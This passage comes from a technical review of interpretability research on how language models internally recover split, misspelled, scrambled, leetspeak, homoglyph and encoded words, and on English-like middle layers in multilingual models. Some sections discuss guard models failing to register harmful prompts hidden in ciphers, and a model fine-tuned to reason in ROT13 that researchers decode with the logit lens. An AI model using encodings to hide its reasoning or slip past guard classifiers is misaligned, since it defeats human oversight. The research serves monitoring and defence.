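The last row comes from a different method, so its earlier peak does not show that these words form sooner. The first two rows are comparable and suggest that misspelling makes a word much harder for the model to recover than splitting alone does. For a third of the misspelled words, the correct word was not the closest match at any layer. The model may still have represented some of them in a form that this lens does not detect.

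To find where the whole-word vector comes from, the group applied the same lens to the updates that feed-forward blocks add to the residual stream. For the misspelled words, the lens decoded these updates as the correct word a few layers before it decoded the hidden state that way, and 70% of the words appeared in at least one update. The group then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the updates that the lens decoded as the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. Retrieval fell from 85% to 18%, while deleting the same number of random updates had little effect.

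Part of that fall is expected, because the test deletes the same vectors that the lens detects. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the accuracy of the model's answers. Llama-2-7B named the capital of a country correctly 95% of the time, and 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. Accuracy was 74% with random updates deleted and 41% with the updates for the country's name deleted. The model was therefore using the whole-word vectors to answer.

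The model can also use these whole-word vectors as inputs. Kaplan's group added them to the model's vocabulary as new tokens, leaving out words they could not read from any layer. They trained two matrices to adjust the new entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On English Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% before the change. On Arabic text, the figures were 53.2% and 53.5%. When the group instead built the new entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's fragments, accuracy fell to 47.3% in English and 21.1% in Arabic. The vectors that the early layers build therefore work much better as inputs than these averages.

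### Fading of the fragments

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tested how long a word's separate fragments remain readable. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At the last token of a multi-token word, the probes' accuracy for both the current and previous tokens dropped sharply in the early layers. Other tokens showed no such drop. The same happened with names, so at "Wars" in "Star Wars" the probes could soon identify neither word. The researchers call this token erasure and interpret it as a trace of the model replacing fragments with a unit of meaning.

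They then used the effect to search for such units. For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, their erasure score is

$$\psi = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\big[w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\big]}{2n+1}$$

where $\delta(t,i)$ is how far the probe's probability for the token at $t+i$ falls between layers 1 and 9 when it reads the hidden state at $t$. The weight $w$ is 1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it comes before it. A sequence scores high when its own tokens fade and the tokens before it do not.

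In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. But it recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in those articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the sequences it found were words or names. So although erasure is clear on average, it doesn't identify individual words well.

The model can also keep a fragment's spelling after these probes can no longer read the fragment. In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B to count how often each letter occurs in a word, again from the last token's hidden state. Accuracy rose sharply in the first two or three layers. For normal words, it then stayed fairly stable, with a slight decline in some middle layers. This could just mean that the hidden state identifies the word, since a probe can learn which letters a known word contains.

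### Which components do the work

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, split words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole into two fragments, and used activation patching to separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward blocks. To measure how well the model rebuilt each word, they used canonicity, which is the cosine similarity at the second-to-last layer between the hidden state at the last fragment and the state for the unsplit word. Canonicity is closely related to the model's next-token predictions. The top prediction matched the one for the unsplit word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

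Whether a model rebuilds a split word can depend on where the split falls. When "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2 predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does after the whole word. When the split is "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

To isolate each component, the researchers built thousands of pairs of splits that share one token, where one split succeeds and the other fails:

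| Shared token | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) |
| First | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) |

The numbers are canonicity scores. In the first pair, the last tokens are identical, so any difference must come from what attention brings in from the first token. Copying the second layer's attention output from "po" + "or" into "err" + "or" made the final state resemble "poor". Across all such pairs, copying this output closed 53% of the gap between the failed and successful runs, more than any other single component. The effect was about one-eighth as large for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the model has no word to assemble.

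When two words share the same first token, attention brings in nearly the same information for both. Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the second layer's feed-forward block closed 53%. So attention carries a signal about the earlier fragment, and the feed-forward block combines that signal with the last fragment. The signal points only weakly toward the finished word, which suggests that attention does not supply the whole word by itself.

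These results place most of the rebuilding much closer to the input than the peak around layer 15 that Kaplan's group found, but the two studies measured different things. Patching shows when a hidden state contains enough information for later layers to finish the word. This can happen long before the state most resembles the word's entry in the embedding table, which is what the lens measures.

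Researchers disagree more substantially about how the feed-forward blocks produce the word. Kaplan's group describe the blocks as a store from which the model retrieves whole words, although they allow that several vectors may combine to form one. Busigin and Pinter argue against retrieval because canonicity rose smoothly, rather than in a sudden step, when they scaled up the block's output. This argument is weak because scaling the output does not change what happened inside the block, so the response could be just as smooth if the block had retrieved the word.

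Words split into more tokens need a few more layers. In Llama-2-7B, the hidden state had enough information to close 80% of the gap by the third layer for two-token splits and by the seventh for six-token splits. Information from the first fragment passes through the middle fragments, reaching each about a layer later than the one before it.

The two stages appeared in all twelve models tested, but their depth varied with how the model represents token positions. Models with rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens and are common in recent models, needed one to five layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. The researchers suggest that direct access to distances lets attention find the previous token in one step, but they did not test this.

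An early hidden state can also predict whether the model will rebuild the word. The researchers subtracted the average third-layer state of failed splits from that of successful ones, then scored new words by their position along the resulting direction. In Llama-2-7B, this score predicted canonicity near the end of the network with an AUC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences. But the test included only the top and bottom fifths, and the cases in between would be harder to predict.

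All these experiments used correctly spelled English words that also exist as single tokens. Rare words, names and typos usually have no single-token version to compare with.

Failures on individual words do not cause large losses on whole tasks. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 20 benchmarks with every text split in unusual ways. The model kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that this robustness varies between languages.

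### Scrambled words

People can often read a word whose inner letters are out of order, as long as the first and last letters stay in place, an effect popularly called typoglycemia. In 2023, Cao and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could accurately reconstruct text with heavily scrambled words, but they compared only inputs and outputs.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Word Form Matters*, looked inside the model. They ran it on a sentence with the original word and on the same sentence with the word scrambled. Their semantic reconstruction score, or SemRecScore, is the cosine between the two hidden states at layer $l$:

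$$\text{SemRecScore}^{(l)} = \frac{x_o^{(l)} \cdot x_s^{(l)}}{\lVert x_o^{(l)}\rVert \, \lVert x_s^{(l)}\rVert}$$

Here $x_o$ is the state for the original word, always a single token, and $x_s$ is the state at the last fragment of the scrambled version. Canonicity is the same measurement for correctly spelled words, taken at one late layer.

The group prepared 7,556 samples from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, each with a target word of at least ten letters. They scrambled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the target word's inner letters. At 50%, for example, "relationship" became "relatinioshp". They also kept 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the other words in the sentence and replaced the rest with underscores. This gave 25 conditions, which they tested on Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 70 billion parameters.

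At the input, the original and scrambled words had unrelated vectors, regardless of the degree of scrambling. The score then rose over the layers, coming close to 1 by the last layer when 25% of the inner letters were scrambled, but reaching only about 0.5 when all of them were. In the 1B and 3B models, the scores kept rising to the end, but in the 70B model, the scores for heavily scrambled words fell in the later layers.

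Context made very little difference. The curves for the five context levels almost coincided, apart from a slight drop when the group removed every other word. The models did not rely more on context when the scrambling was heavier. Wang's group conclude that the models depend mainly on a word's form, unlike people, who use context more when a word is hard to recognize.

In the same study, the last fragment of a word gave more attention weight to that word's fragments when the scrambling was heavier, with certain attention heads contributing most. But this measure adds up the weights for all of the word's fragments. Heavier scrambling probably splits the word into more fragments, which would raise the total even if the heads worked in the same way.

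### How to interpret a score of 0.5

SemRecScore is a raw cosine similarity, and Wang's group did not subtract the average score for mismatched words. A score of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the model has recovered half of the word's meaning.

The patching experiments by Busigin and Pinter offer a rough comparison. Near the end of Llama-2-7B, failed splits had an average cosine of about 0.43 with the other word in the pair (for example, "err" + "or" with "poor"). The failed splits of "food" and "error" had a cosine of about 0.5 with the correct word. If cosines are similar in the newer Llama models, a fully scrambled word at 0.5 is closer to a failure than to a partial success. The near-perfect scores for light scrambling are much stronger evidence of recovery.

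Wang's group tested the score by comparing versions of the same word scrambled to different degrees. When the degrees differed greatly, the version with the lower score almost always changed the model's predicted continuation more. This only partly supports the score, because heavier scrambling could lower the score and change the continuation for separate reasons.

The final layers are also a poor place to measure word meaning, because they prepare the prediction of the next token. Their states can be similar for different words or different for the same word, depending on which continuations are likely. *TokDrift* (2025) compares hidden states before and after changes in how program code is split into tokens. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the similarity starts near 0, rises in the middle layers and drops again in the last layer.

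This makes the late decline in the 70B model harder to interpret. Wang's group suggests that larger models reinterpret a heavily scrambled word as an unrelated one. The model may instead have recovered the word in the middle layers and then predicted a different continuation, perhaps because scrambled text tends to be followed by more scrambled text. Testing whether the middle-layer state still works as the original word in another prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

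Finally, the score covers only the last fragment, so it misses any word the model completes at a later position, such as the following space or punctuation mark.

### Why context made little difference

The experiment's design partly explains the missing effect of context. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so the words after the scrambled one could not have affected its hidden state. Only the earlier words could help, and the underscores that replaced them are an unusual context that might also affect the model.

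The choice of long words matters even more, because a long word's letters can usually spell only one word. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, counted how many English words become identical when the order of their inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. In the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, 1,372 of about 1.1 million distinct words did, or 0.12%. The share rose to 1.27% when they ignored the order of all the letters. Such pairs are probably even rarer among words of ten or more letters. A model that can use the letters of "relatinioshp" therefore needs little help from the rest of the sentence to identify the word.

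Context could be more important for short words. To test this, Sperduti and Moreo removed each ambiguous word from its sentence and had BERT, an older language model that uses the words on both sides of a gap, choose between the candidates. It chose correctly in 96.6% of about 2.6 million sentences, but some pairs were difficult, and it recovered "spectre" over "sceptre" only 39% of the time. The rest of each sentence was spelled correctly, so the result shows that context is enough to separate most pairs, but not that a model uses it when reading scrambled text.

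The same researchers trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia text with the inner letters of each word in alphabetical order. The average score on a set of language tasks was 0.675, compared with 0.712 for a model trained equally long on normal text. With four times as much training, the score on sorted text rose to 0.709. A model trained on words with all their letters sorted stayed at 0.694. But alphabetical sorting always turns a word into the same string, so these models could learn the new spellings like any other vocabulary, without unscrambling anything. Random scrambling gives a model many versions of each word, most of which it has never encountered.

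### Neurons that respond to typos

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, give context a larger role. They asked models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to name the word that matches a dictionary definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only the definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into an important word, turning "young" into "youneg", for example. As a control, they split the correctly spelled word into the same number of tokens as the misspelled one, such as "y" and "oung".

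A neuron here is a single unit in a feed-forward block. For each neuron $n$, the group compared its average activation $s_n$ in the three versions:

$$\Delta_n = s_n^{\text{typo}} - \max\left(s_n^{\text{clean}},\, s_n^{\text{split}}\right)$$

Typo neurons here are the 0.5% of neurons with the highest values. Many of them were in the first fifth of the layers in Gemma 2, and in the last fifth in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. All the models also had many in the layers between.

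Switching off the typo neurons shows that they are useful but not specific to typos. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, accuracy on definitions with a typo fell from 86% to 73%, but accuracy on clean definitions fell more, from 100% to 84%. Switching off random neurons had almost no effect on either. In the 27-billion-parameter version, switching off the typo neurons lowered accuracy by only four percentage points on both kinds of text.

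When a Gemma 2 model answered correctly despite a typo, more of its typo neurons were between 20% and 40% of the way through the network. Tsuji's group conclude from earlier research on middle layers that these layers repair typos using the wider context. They did not test this by removing the context, and they acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs.

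This result need not contradict the finding by Wang's group that context hardly matters. SemRecScore measures the hidden state only at the misspelled word. In the definition task, the model can also make up for a damaged word later, when it combines the whole definition into an answer.

### Leetspeak and look-alike letters

Published evidence on how models process leetspeak layer by layer is thin. The closest evidence comes from the letter-counting probe by Hou and colleagues, who also applied it to words with leetspeak-style substitutions. As with normal words, accuracy rose sharply in the first two or three layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, then levelled off or declined slightly until about layer 20 before rising again. Throughout the network, the probe recovered the letters of altered words less accurately than those of normal words, but more accurately than those of random strings.

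This shows that information about the written characters survives to the later layers. It does not show whether "fl0w3r" ever comes to resemble "flower", because the probe counted the characters in the input and did not test for the intended word. The reason for the late rise is unclear, though one possibility is that the model is preparing to copy the characters.

Larger models can reverse such substitutions when told to. In one test, GPT-5 restored 91% of whole prompts exactly and GPT-4 restored 79%. Qwen-2.5-32B restored only 12% exactly, but its answers had an average similarity to the originals of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen-2.5-7B restored none exactly, and its average similarity was 0.57. Some of the prompts were harmful, so refusals may have lowered some of these scores.

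The evidence on look-alike characters, known as homoglyphs, comes only from models' answers. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look the same on screen, but the tokenizer treats them as different characters. The model has no access to their shapes, so it can learn that they are related only from its training text. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular chatbots identified many individual look-alikes but missed others, including a version of the digit 7 that people read easily. Models may learn each substitution separately, which would explain the uneven results. Applying SemRecScore to words containing look-alikes, with unrelated words as a baseline, would show whether the representations of words with recognized look-alikes converge with those of the normal spellings, and at which layer.

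## How far models decode Base64, ROT13 and other ciphers internally

A leetspeak word such as "fl0w3r" keeps most of its letters, but ROT13 and Base64 replace the whole spelling. A model can treat "sybjre" (ROT13) or "Zmxvd2Vy" (Base64) like "flower" only if it has learned the encoding rule or the encoded forms of many words.

The model can use this knowledge to write out the plain text and then answer as if the user had written in English, or it can answer directly, recovering the meaning inside its layers. Only a direct answer requires internal decoding, so a correct answer on its own is weak evidence that hidden states for encoded and plain text become similar.

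### What decoding requires

ROT13 replaces each letter with a fixed counterpart, so "flower" always becomes "sybjre". Decoding is difficult because the tokenizer splits "sybjre" into fragments and gives the network no direct record of their letters. The model has to recover each fragment's spelling, replace the letters, and combine them with those of the neighbouring fragments. For frequent words, it may skip these steps and use a memorized pair, such as "gur" for "the".

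Base64 is harder because it mixes neighbouring letters. It takes the 24 bits of three bytes and cuts them into four groups of six, each of which stands for one of 64 characters. The first half of "flower" becomes "Zmxv":

```
f         l         o
01100110  01101100  01101111

011001  100110  110001  101111
Z       m       x       v
```

The "m" combines the last two bits of "f" with the first four of "l", so it corresponds to no single letter. The word can also start at the first, second or third byte of a group, which gives it three encodings:

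| "flower" starts at | Characters that depend only on "flower" |
|---|---|
| first byte | Zmxvd2Vy |
| second byte | Zsb3dlc |
| third byte | mbG93ZX |

In the last two cases, the characters at the word's edges also depend on neighboring letters. Tokenizers then cut the string at points unrelated to the words or to the four-character groups.

In *LLMs Understand Base64*, a 2024 blog post, Florian Hartmann suggests that models learn Base64 because many web pages contain it, and decoding it helps to predict the text on those pages.

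### Encoded and plain sentences in general models

The broadest layer-by-layer measurement covers 20 encodings in Llama-3.3-70B, and the U-Scores are low across the layers. Verma and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the model fails to represent similarity of meaning in encoded text.

The curve averages 20 encodings. Fourteen are Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter one to seven places forward or backward, so the average mostly reflects small alphabet shifts. The others include Base64, hexadecimal, ASCII codes and leetspeak. ROT13 is not among the 20. Base64 has only a twentieth of the weight, so its score could be much higher without noticeably changing the curve.

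The U-Score may also understate how much the model decodes. It averages the hidden states of all tokens, and shifted text has only about two characters per token, so most tokens end partway through a word. A strong signal common to all encoded sentences, such as "this is a cipher", would lower the score further. Retrieval accuracy would avoid this last problem.

The model's answers suggest that the low score is at least partly real. When Verma's group asked Llama-3.3-70B whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, it was less accurate on the encoded versions than on translations into natural languages.

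Evan Maunder's comparison of one sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64 seems to point the other way, but it doesn't establish that the model decoded the Base64. The hidden states for the three versions became similar early in the network, as Ng reports in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*. But similarity was measured with raw cosines, which in Ng's own test were high even for unrelated sentences, so the Base64 string could have scored just as high without being decoded. With only one sentence, there are no mismatched pairs to show what unrelated text would score. The model might also have memorized parts of that string. A better test would add a second sentence in Base64 and check whether each encoding is closer to its own English original than to the other.

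The two results do not conflict, because a sentence and its encoding can have a raw cosine of 0.9 and a U-Score of zero. Differences between models may also contribute. Ng's larger experiments in *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* do not resolve this, because they include neither Llama-3.3-70B nor any Base64 text.

Evidence from probes is also uncertain. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied two guard models, which are language models that classify prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained linear probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in plain English, then applied them to 19 altered or encoded versions. By an ordinary significance test, the probes appeared to work on 17 of the versions in one guard and 12 in the other. Much of this signal came from length, because the harmful and harmless prompts differed in length and the encodings preserved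 the difference.

After Zhang's group controlled for length and for encodings that the underlying models cannot decode at all, four versions remained in each guard, all of them surface changes such as look-alike letters, invisible characters or reordered words. The group classifies the true ciphers as unmeasured, because a linear probe can miss content that the model stores in another form.

### Decoding by writing out the plain text

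A model can write out the plain text of an encoded message even if its hidden states at the encoded input don't resemble those of the plain sentence. Each forward pass (one run through all the layers) produces one token, so a model that writes out a Base64 message decodes only a few characters at a time. Attention can bring in the matching part of the input, and the words already written help predict the next ones. Once the model has written the plain text, later passes can process it like any other English.

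*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from late 2025, tests this kind of transcription in both directions. The models had no tools and wrote only the result, although GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning because the API used for the test can't turn reasoning off completely. The 1,700 test strings ranged from common words to random strings thousands of characters long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was exactly right 75.9% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7% and GPT-5 65.8%. Many errors were small. If outputs at least 95% similar to the correct answer also count, the two Claude models score 91.6% and 89.7%.

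Random strings help to show whether a model has memorized encodings or learned a general rule. Small models could handle common words and technical phrases but not random characters, which suggests that they had memorized frequent encodings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded random strings of about 130 characters 58% of the time and perfectly encoded them 42% of the time. It can't have memorized such strings whole, so the benchmark's author concludes that larger models use something like an algorithm. They could still rely heavily on memory, though, because Base64 encodes each group of three bytes separately, and letters and digits form only 62³, or about 238,000, different groups of three.

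Leading models have since become more reliable at decoding. In a control test from *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 Base64 messages and at least 53 of 56 hexadecimal ones.

Models can also decode letter shifts by writing out each step. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, but rose again between shifts of 20 and 25. This fits a process that counts along the alphabet in the shorter direction and sometimes miscounts, since moving one letter forward undoes a shift of 25. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, even though it needs the most counting. This is probably because ROT13 is common on the internet, so the models had memorized its letter pairs and partly relied on them even when writing out the steps.

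*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) concludes that models can decrypt only the encodings that occur in their training text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini all struggled with the harder ciphers and with Bacon's cipher, which has a simple rule but is rare in training text. Bacon's cipher also multiplies the number of tokens by 7.93, so this result cannot show whether rarity or length was the main obstacle.

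Written reasoning helps, but in 2025 it was not enough for every classical cipher. *CipherBank* tested models on 2,358 problems using nine encryption algorithms. Models trained to reason in writing, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, differed significantly from chat models such as GPT-4o, but also had clear weaknesses.

Text respelled by sound is easier for current models to decode. In *CyrillicQA* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 answered more than 80% of questions correctly when they were respelled in Cyrillic letters or in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Its accuracy with phonetic spelling was not significantly lower than with normal spelling, although the phonetic text took nearly one token per character. A model can therefore still answer questions when words are split into single characters. The result does not show where in the model the decoding happens.

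### English words in a model trained to write ROT13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) looked inside a model they had trained to use a cipher. They had first tried to get open models to reason in ROT13 by prompting alone, but Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models could not do so legibly, even for a question as simple as the capital of Hawaii. The closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku could, but the researchers had no access to its hidden states.

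They therefore fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They made 85,500 training examples by collecting the model's own responses to user prompts and converting the reasoning into ROT13, while leaving the answers in English. The training made only small, low-rank changes to the attention and feed-forward weights and left the embedding and unembedding matrices unchanged.

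The test had 50 questions that each require two intermediate facts. One asks for the capital of the birth state of the first American woman in space, so the model must identify Sally Ride and then California. The model gave the correct final answer 72% of the time. Its encoded reasoning named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, with some allowance for spelling errors.

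Fang and Marks then applied the logit lens at each position in the encoded reasoning. They measured how much probability each layer assigned to the English translation of the ROT13 word that the model was completing. This probability peaked around layer 58 of 80. At layer 40, the output was mostly unrelated fragments, but it included some correct words, such as "Roosevelt" and "president", and a few Chinese words that fitted the reasoning, such as the word for "therefore".

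To reconstruct whole passages without using the ROT13 rule, the researchers built an automatic pipeline:

1. The logit lens lists the most likely word at every position, and the program drops repeated words.
2. A small Llama model with 8 billion parameters turns the list into readable English.
3. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model compares the result with the true reasoning and gives a score from 0 to 10.

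Reconstructions from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging the lens scores over layers 54 to 62 helped very little, but keeping only the lens's high-confidence words improved the results significantly. For a question about the president in 1905, the filtered list included "Roosevelt was indeed born New York City". The paraphrasing model can fill gaps with plausible guesses, so the raw list is better evidence of what the hidden states contain.

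The lens results mostly concern writing ROT13. They suggest that the model first represents the next word in English and then converts it to ROT13 in its last layers. They do not establish that the model decodes ROT13 when reading it.

A second experiment compared plain and encoded text more directly. For each person or state, the researchers saved the hidden state at the end of the plain name and subtracted the average state for random words. They measured the cosine similarity between this vector and the hidden states in the encoded reasoning. The similarity was highest near encoded mentions of the same name, and the contrast with random positions was strongest around layer 20. An encoded name and its plain form therefore have similar representations well before the layers where the English word is easiest to read with the logit lens. But the model was writing these names itself, so the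 similarity may come from planning the name as well as from reading it. Testing the model on ROT13 text from another source would separate the effects of reading and planning.

The fine-tuned model descends from Llama-3.3-70B, the model in which encoded sentences had such low U-Scores. Small changes to its weights were enough to connect ROT13 with the representations it already used for English. The training method may partly explain this. Fang and Marks note that light training on translations of the model's own reasoning favours reusing existing representations. A model that developed its own code during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, might use representations that are less like English and harder to read with the lens.

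### A transformer trained only on substitution ciphers

ROT13 has a fixed key, but in a general substitution cipher any letter can stand for any other, and the solver has to work out the key from the text. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained small transformers to solve these ciphers in a single forward pass.

Their main model has 12 layers and 85 million parameters. They trained it on English quotations, encrypting each one with a random key and leaving spaces and punctuation unchanged. This model is better suited to the task than a general language model because every letter is its own token and attention can use the text on both sides. Before producing the answer, it also averages the hidden states of all occurrences of each cipher letter, so the same letter always gets the same translation.

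For texts shorter than 128 characters, the model got an average of 1.09% of characters wrong, compared with 7.68% for the best earlier neural method. It often made five or more errors on texts with fewer than 30 characters, but texts that short usually have several possible solutions. Once texts reached about 75 characters, more than 90% of its solutions had at most one error.

The model had also learned a general method. When Shen and Smith limited the number of different keys in training, 1,500 were enough for high accuracy on new keys, while 1,000 were not. The models trained on fewer keys reached a low training error faster, which suggests that they were memorizing.

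To see how the solution develops, the researchers used early-exit decoding, which works like the logit lens. They applied the model's final steps, including the averaging over letters, to the hidden states after each layer. The error rate fell from layer to layer. In the example they show, the model first guesses frequent letters, then forms common words, and produces a coherent sentence only in the deepest layers.

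Shen and Smith also trained linear probes to read the plain text from each layer, and compared the results with the true text by counting sequences of one to eight letters. The counts of single letters matched well even in the early layers, while longer sequences matched only in later layers. They conclude that the model works like a human solver, starting with letter frequencies and moving on to words.

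The falling error rate is solid evidence of gradual decoding, but the probe results are weaker evidence about strategy. Counts of single letters can match even if the letters are in the wrong places. Longer sequences also have to lag behind single letters, because one wrong letter makes the whole sequence wrong. If 80% of letters are correct and the errors are scattered, only about 17% of eight-letter sequences are fully correct. This lag would appear even if the model used no separate stage for words.

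A general language model did far worse on a similar task in *Rashid* (2026). The researchers gave it text in one of five languages, encrypted with an unknown substitution, and asked it to guess the language, identify the encryption method, decipher the text and translate it. The model consistently guessed English for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. Polish was the only language it often identified correctly. Its deciphered text scored below 5 out of 100 for every language, close to random, on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text.

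A version of ALICE trained on seven languages got 2.8% of characters wrong on a passage from a 17th-century encrypted book, without being told the language. ALICE can infer an unknown key in one pass with 12 layers, so the general model's failure is more likely to come from its training and its multi-letter tokens than from a lack of layers.

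## English words in the middle layers of multilingual models

The model that Fang and Marks trained to write ROT13 has readable English words in its later middle layers and produces the cipher only near the output. Wendler and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in natural languages. For example, when Llama-2 translates "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens shows the English word "flower" in the middle layers. Later studies found other languages in the middle layers of other models, and a 2026 comparison showed that the same hidden state can look English or not depending on the method used to read it. These findings complicate the common summary that multilingual models think in English.

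### The experiments on Llama-2

Meta trained Llama-2 on two trillion tokens of text, 89.7% of it English. Only 0.13% was Chinese and 0.17% German, but that is still 2.6 billion and 3.4 billion tokens. Wendler's group asked whether such a model internally translates a question into English, works on it in English and translates the answer back, as some prompting methods do explicitly.

The logit lens gives probabilities for tokens, and a token often belongs to several languages. For example, "an" is common in English, French and German. The group therefore wrote prompts with one obvious next word that looks different in each language.

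| Task | Prompt | Correct next word |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur" | 花 |
| Repetition | four Chinese words, each written twice, then 花 written once | 花 |
| Cloze | two Chinese descriptions with the missing word supplied, then one of a common gift found in gardens | 花 |

The 139 Chinese test words are single tokens, like their English counterparts, so the group could compare the probability of 花 directly with that of "flower". For words that take several tokens, they added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word $w_\ell$ in language $\ell$:

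$$P(\ell \mid h) = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{Start}(w_\ell)} P(t \mid h)$$

The starting tokens for "flower" include "f", "fl" and "flow" as well as the whole word. Including these shorter tokens can slightly overstate a language's probability, since "f" also begins many unrelated words.

The group applied the lens only at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The results are therefore better evidence of how Llama-2 arrives at a word it is about to write than of how it represents the foreign words it has read.

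### Three phases

On the translation and cloze tasks, all three sizes of Llama-2 behaved alike. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply and then declined, while the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook it and shot up in the last five layers. For translation into Chinese with the 80-layer model, the group divided the process into three phases:

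| Layers | Most probable language | Entropy of the lens reading | Token energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | none | about 14 bits | about 20% |
| 41–70 | English | 1–2 bits | about 20% |
| 71–80 | Chinese | low | rises to 30% |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. An even spread over Llama-2's 32,000 tokens would give about 15 bits, so the lens's output at 14 bits is nearly uninformative. At 1 to 2 bits, the output is about as uncertain as a choice among two to four equally likely tokens.

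The same order appeared for German, French and Russian, and in Mistral-7B, a model from another developer. The main exception was the Chinese repetition task, where the Chinese word rose at the same time as the English one or even faster. Wendler's group suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a language has its own whole-word tokens, as all the Chinese test words did. Their Estonian results fit this explanation poorly, because Estonian has almost no such tokens but also overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task. Copying may require less processing of meaning than translation does.

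### A concept space closer to English

The three phases could mean that Llama-2 translates into English and then continues as if it had read English. Wendler's group prefer another explanation, based on the geometry of the hidden states.

They measured how much of a hidden state the output step can read. Each vocabulary entry $t$ has an output vector $u_t$, which is its row in the unembedding matrix. The token energy of a state $h$ compares its alignment with these vectors to their alignment with one another:

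$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

An energy of 100% would mean that a hidden state is as well aligned with the output vectors as a typical output vector is. In the 80-layer model, the energy stayed near 20% until about layer 70. So even when "flower" has most of the probability, most of the hidden state points in directions that hardly affect the next word. Some of this must be information that the model needs later. For instance, the state has to include the target language, because the English word alone does not determine whether to write 花 or "Blume".

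In the group's account, the model joins tokens into words and larger units in the first phase. In the second, the state enters what they call concept space, where it is close to the output vectors of all words that express the concept. The vectors of English words are closest because the model saw much more English in training. In the last phase, the model picks the word in the target language and drops whatever it does not need to predict the next token.

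They illustrate this with a sphere in three dimensions, although the model's hidden states have 8,192. The left–right axis stands for language, with English on the left and Chinese on the right. The front–back axis stands for a concept, such as sweetness, and the vertical axis for everything else, including context. The output vectors lie on the equator, and the English ones extend further along the concept axis. When a hidden state rotates from the top toward the concept "sweet", it matches the English word best, even though it has not moved to the English side. Only the last layers rotate it toward the Chinese word.

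The English words in the middle layers are only the nearest labels for something the model has represented in another form. This differs from translation because the model never produces an English word and then works from that word. The model can still be biased toward English, because concepts learned mostly from English text may follow English distinctions and associations.

The geometric evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't establish it. Hidden states probably also have low token energy when Llama-2 processes ordinary English, since they have to carry context there too, so low energy alone can't distinguish a concept space from English processing. Wendler's group acknowledge that they know little about the structure of the full, high-dimensional concept space.

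### Models trained on other languages

If the English words come from the mix of languages in the training data, a different mix should produce different words. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, using 166 words in English, French, Japanese and Chinese.

| Model | Training text | Languages in the middle layers when the answer is Japanese |
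|---|---|---|
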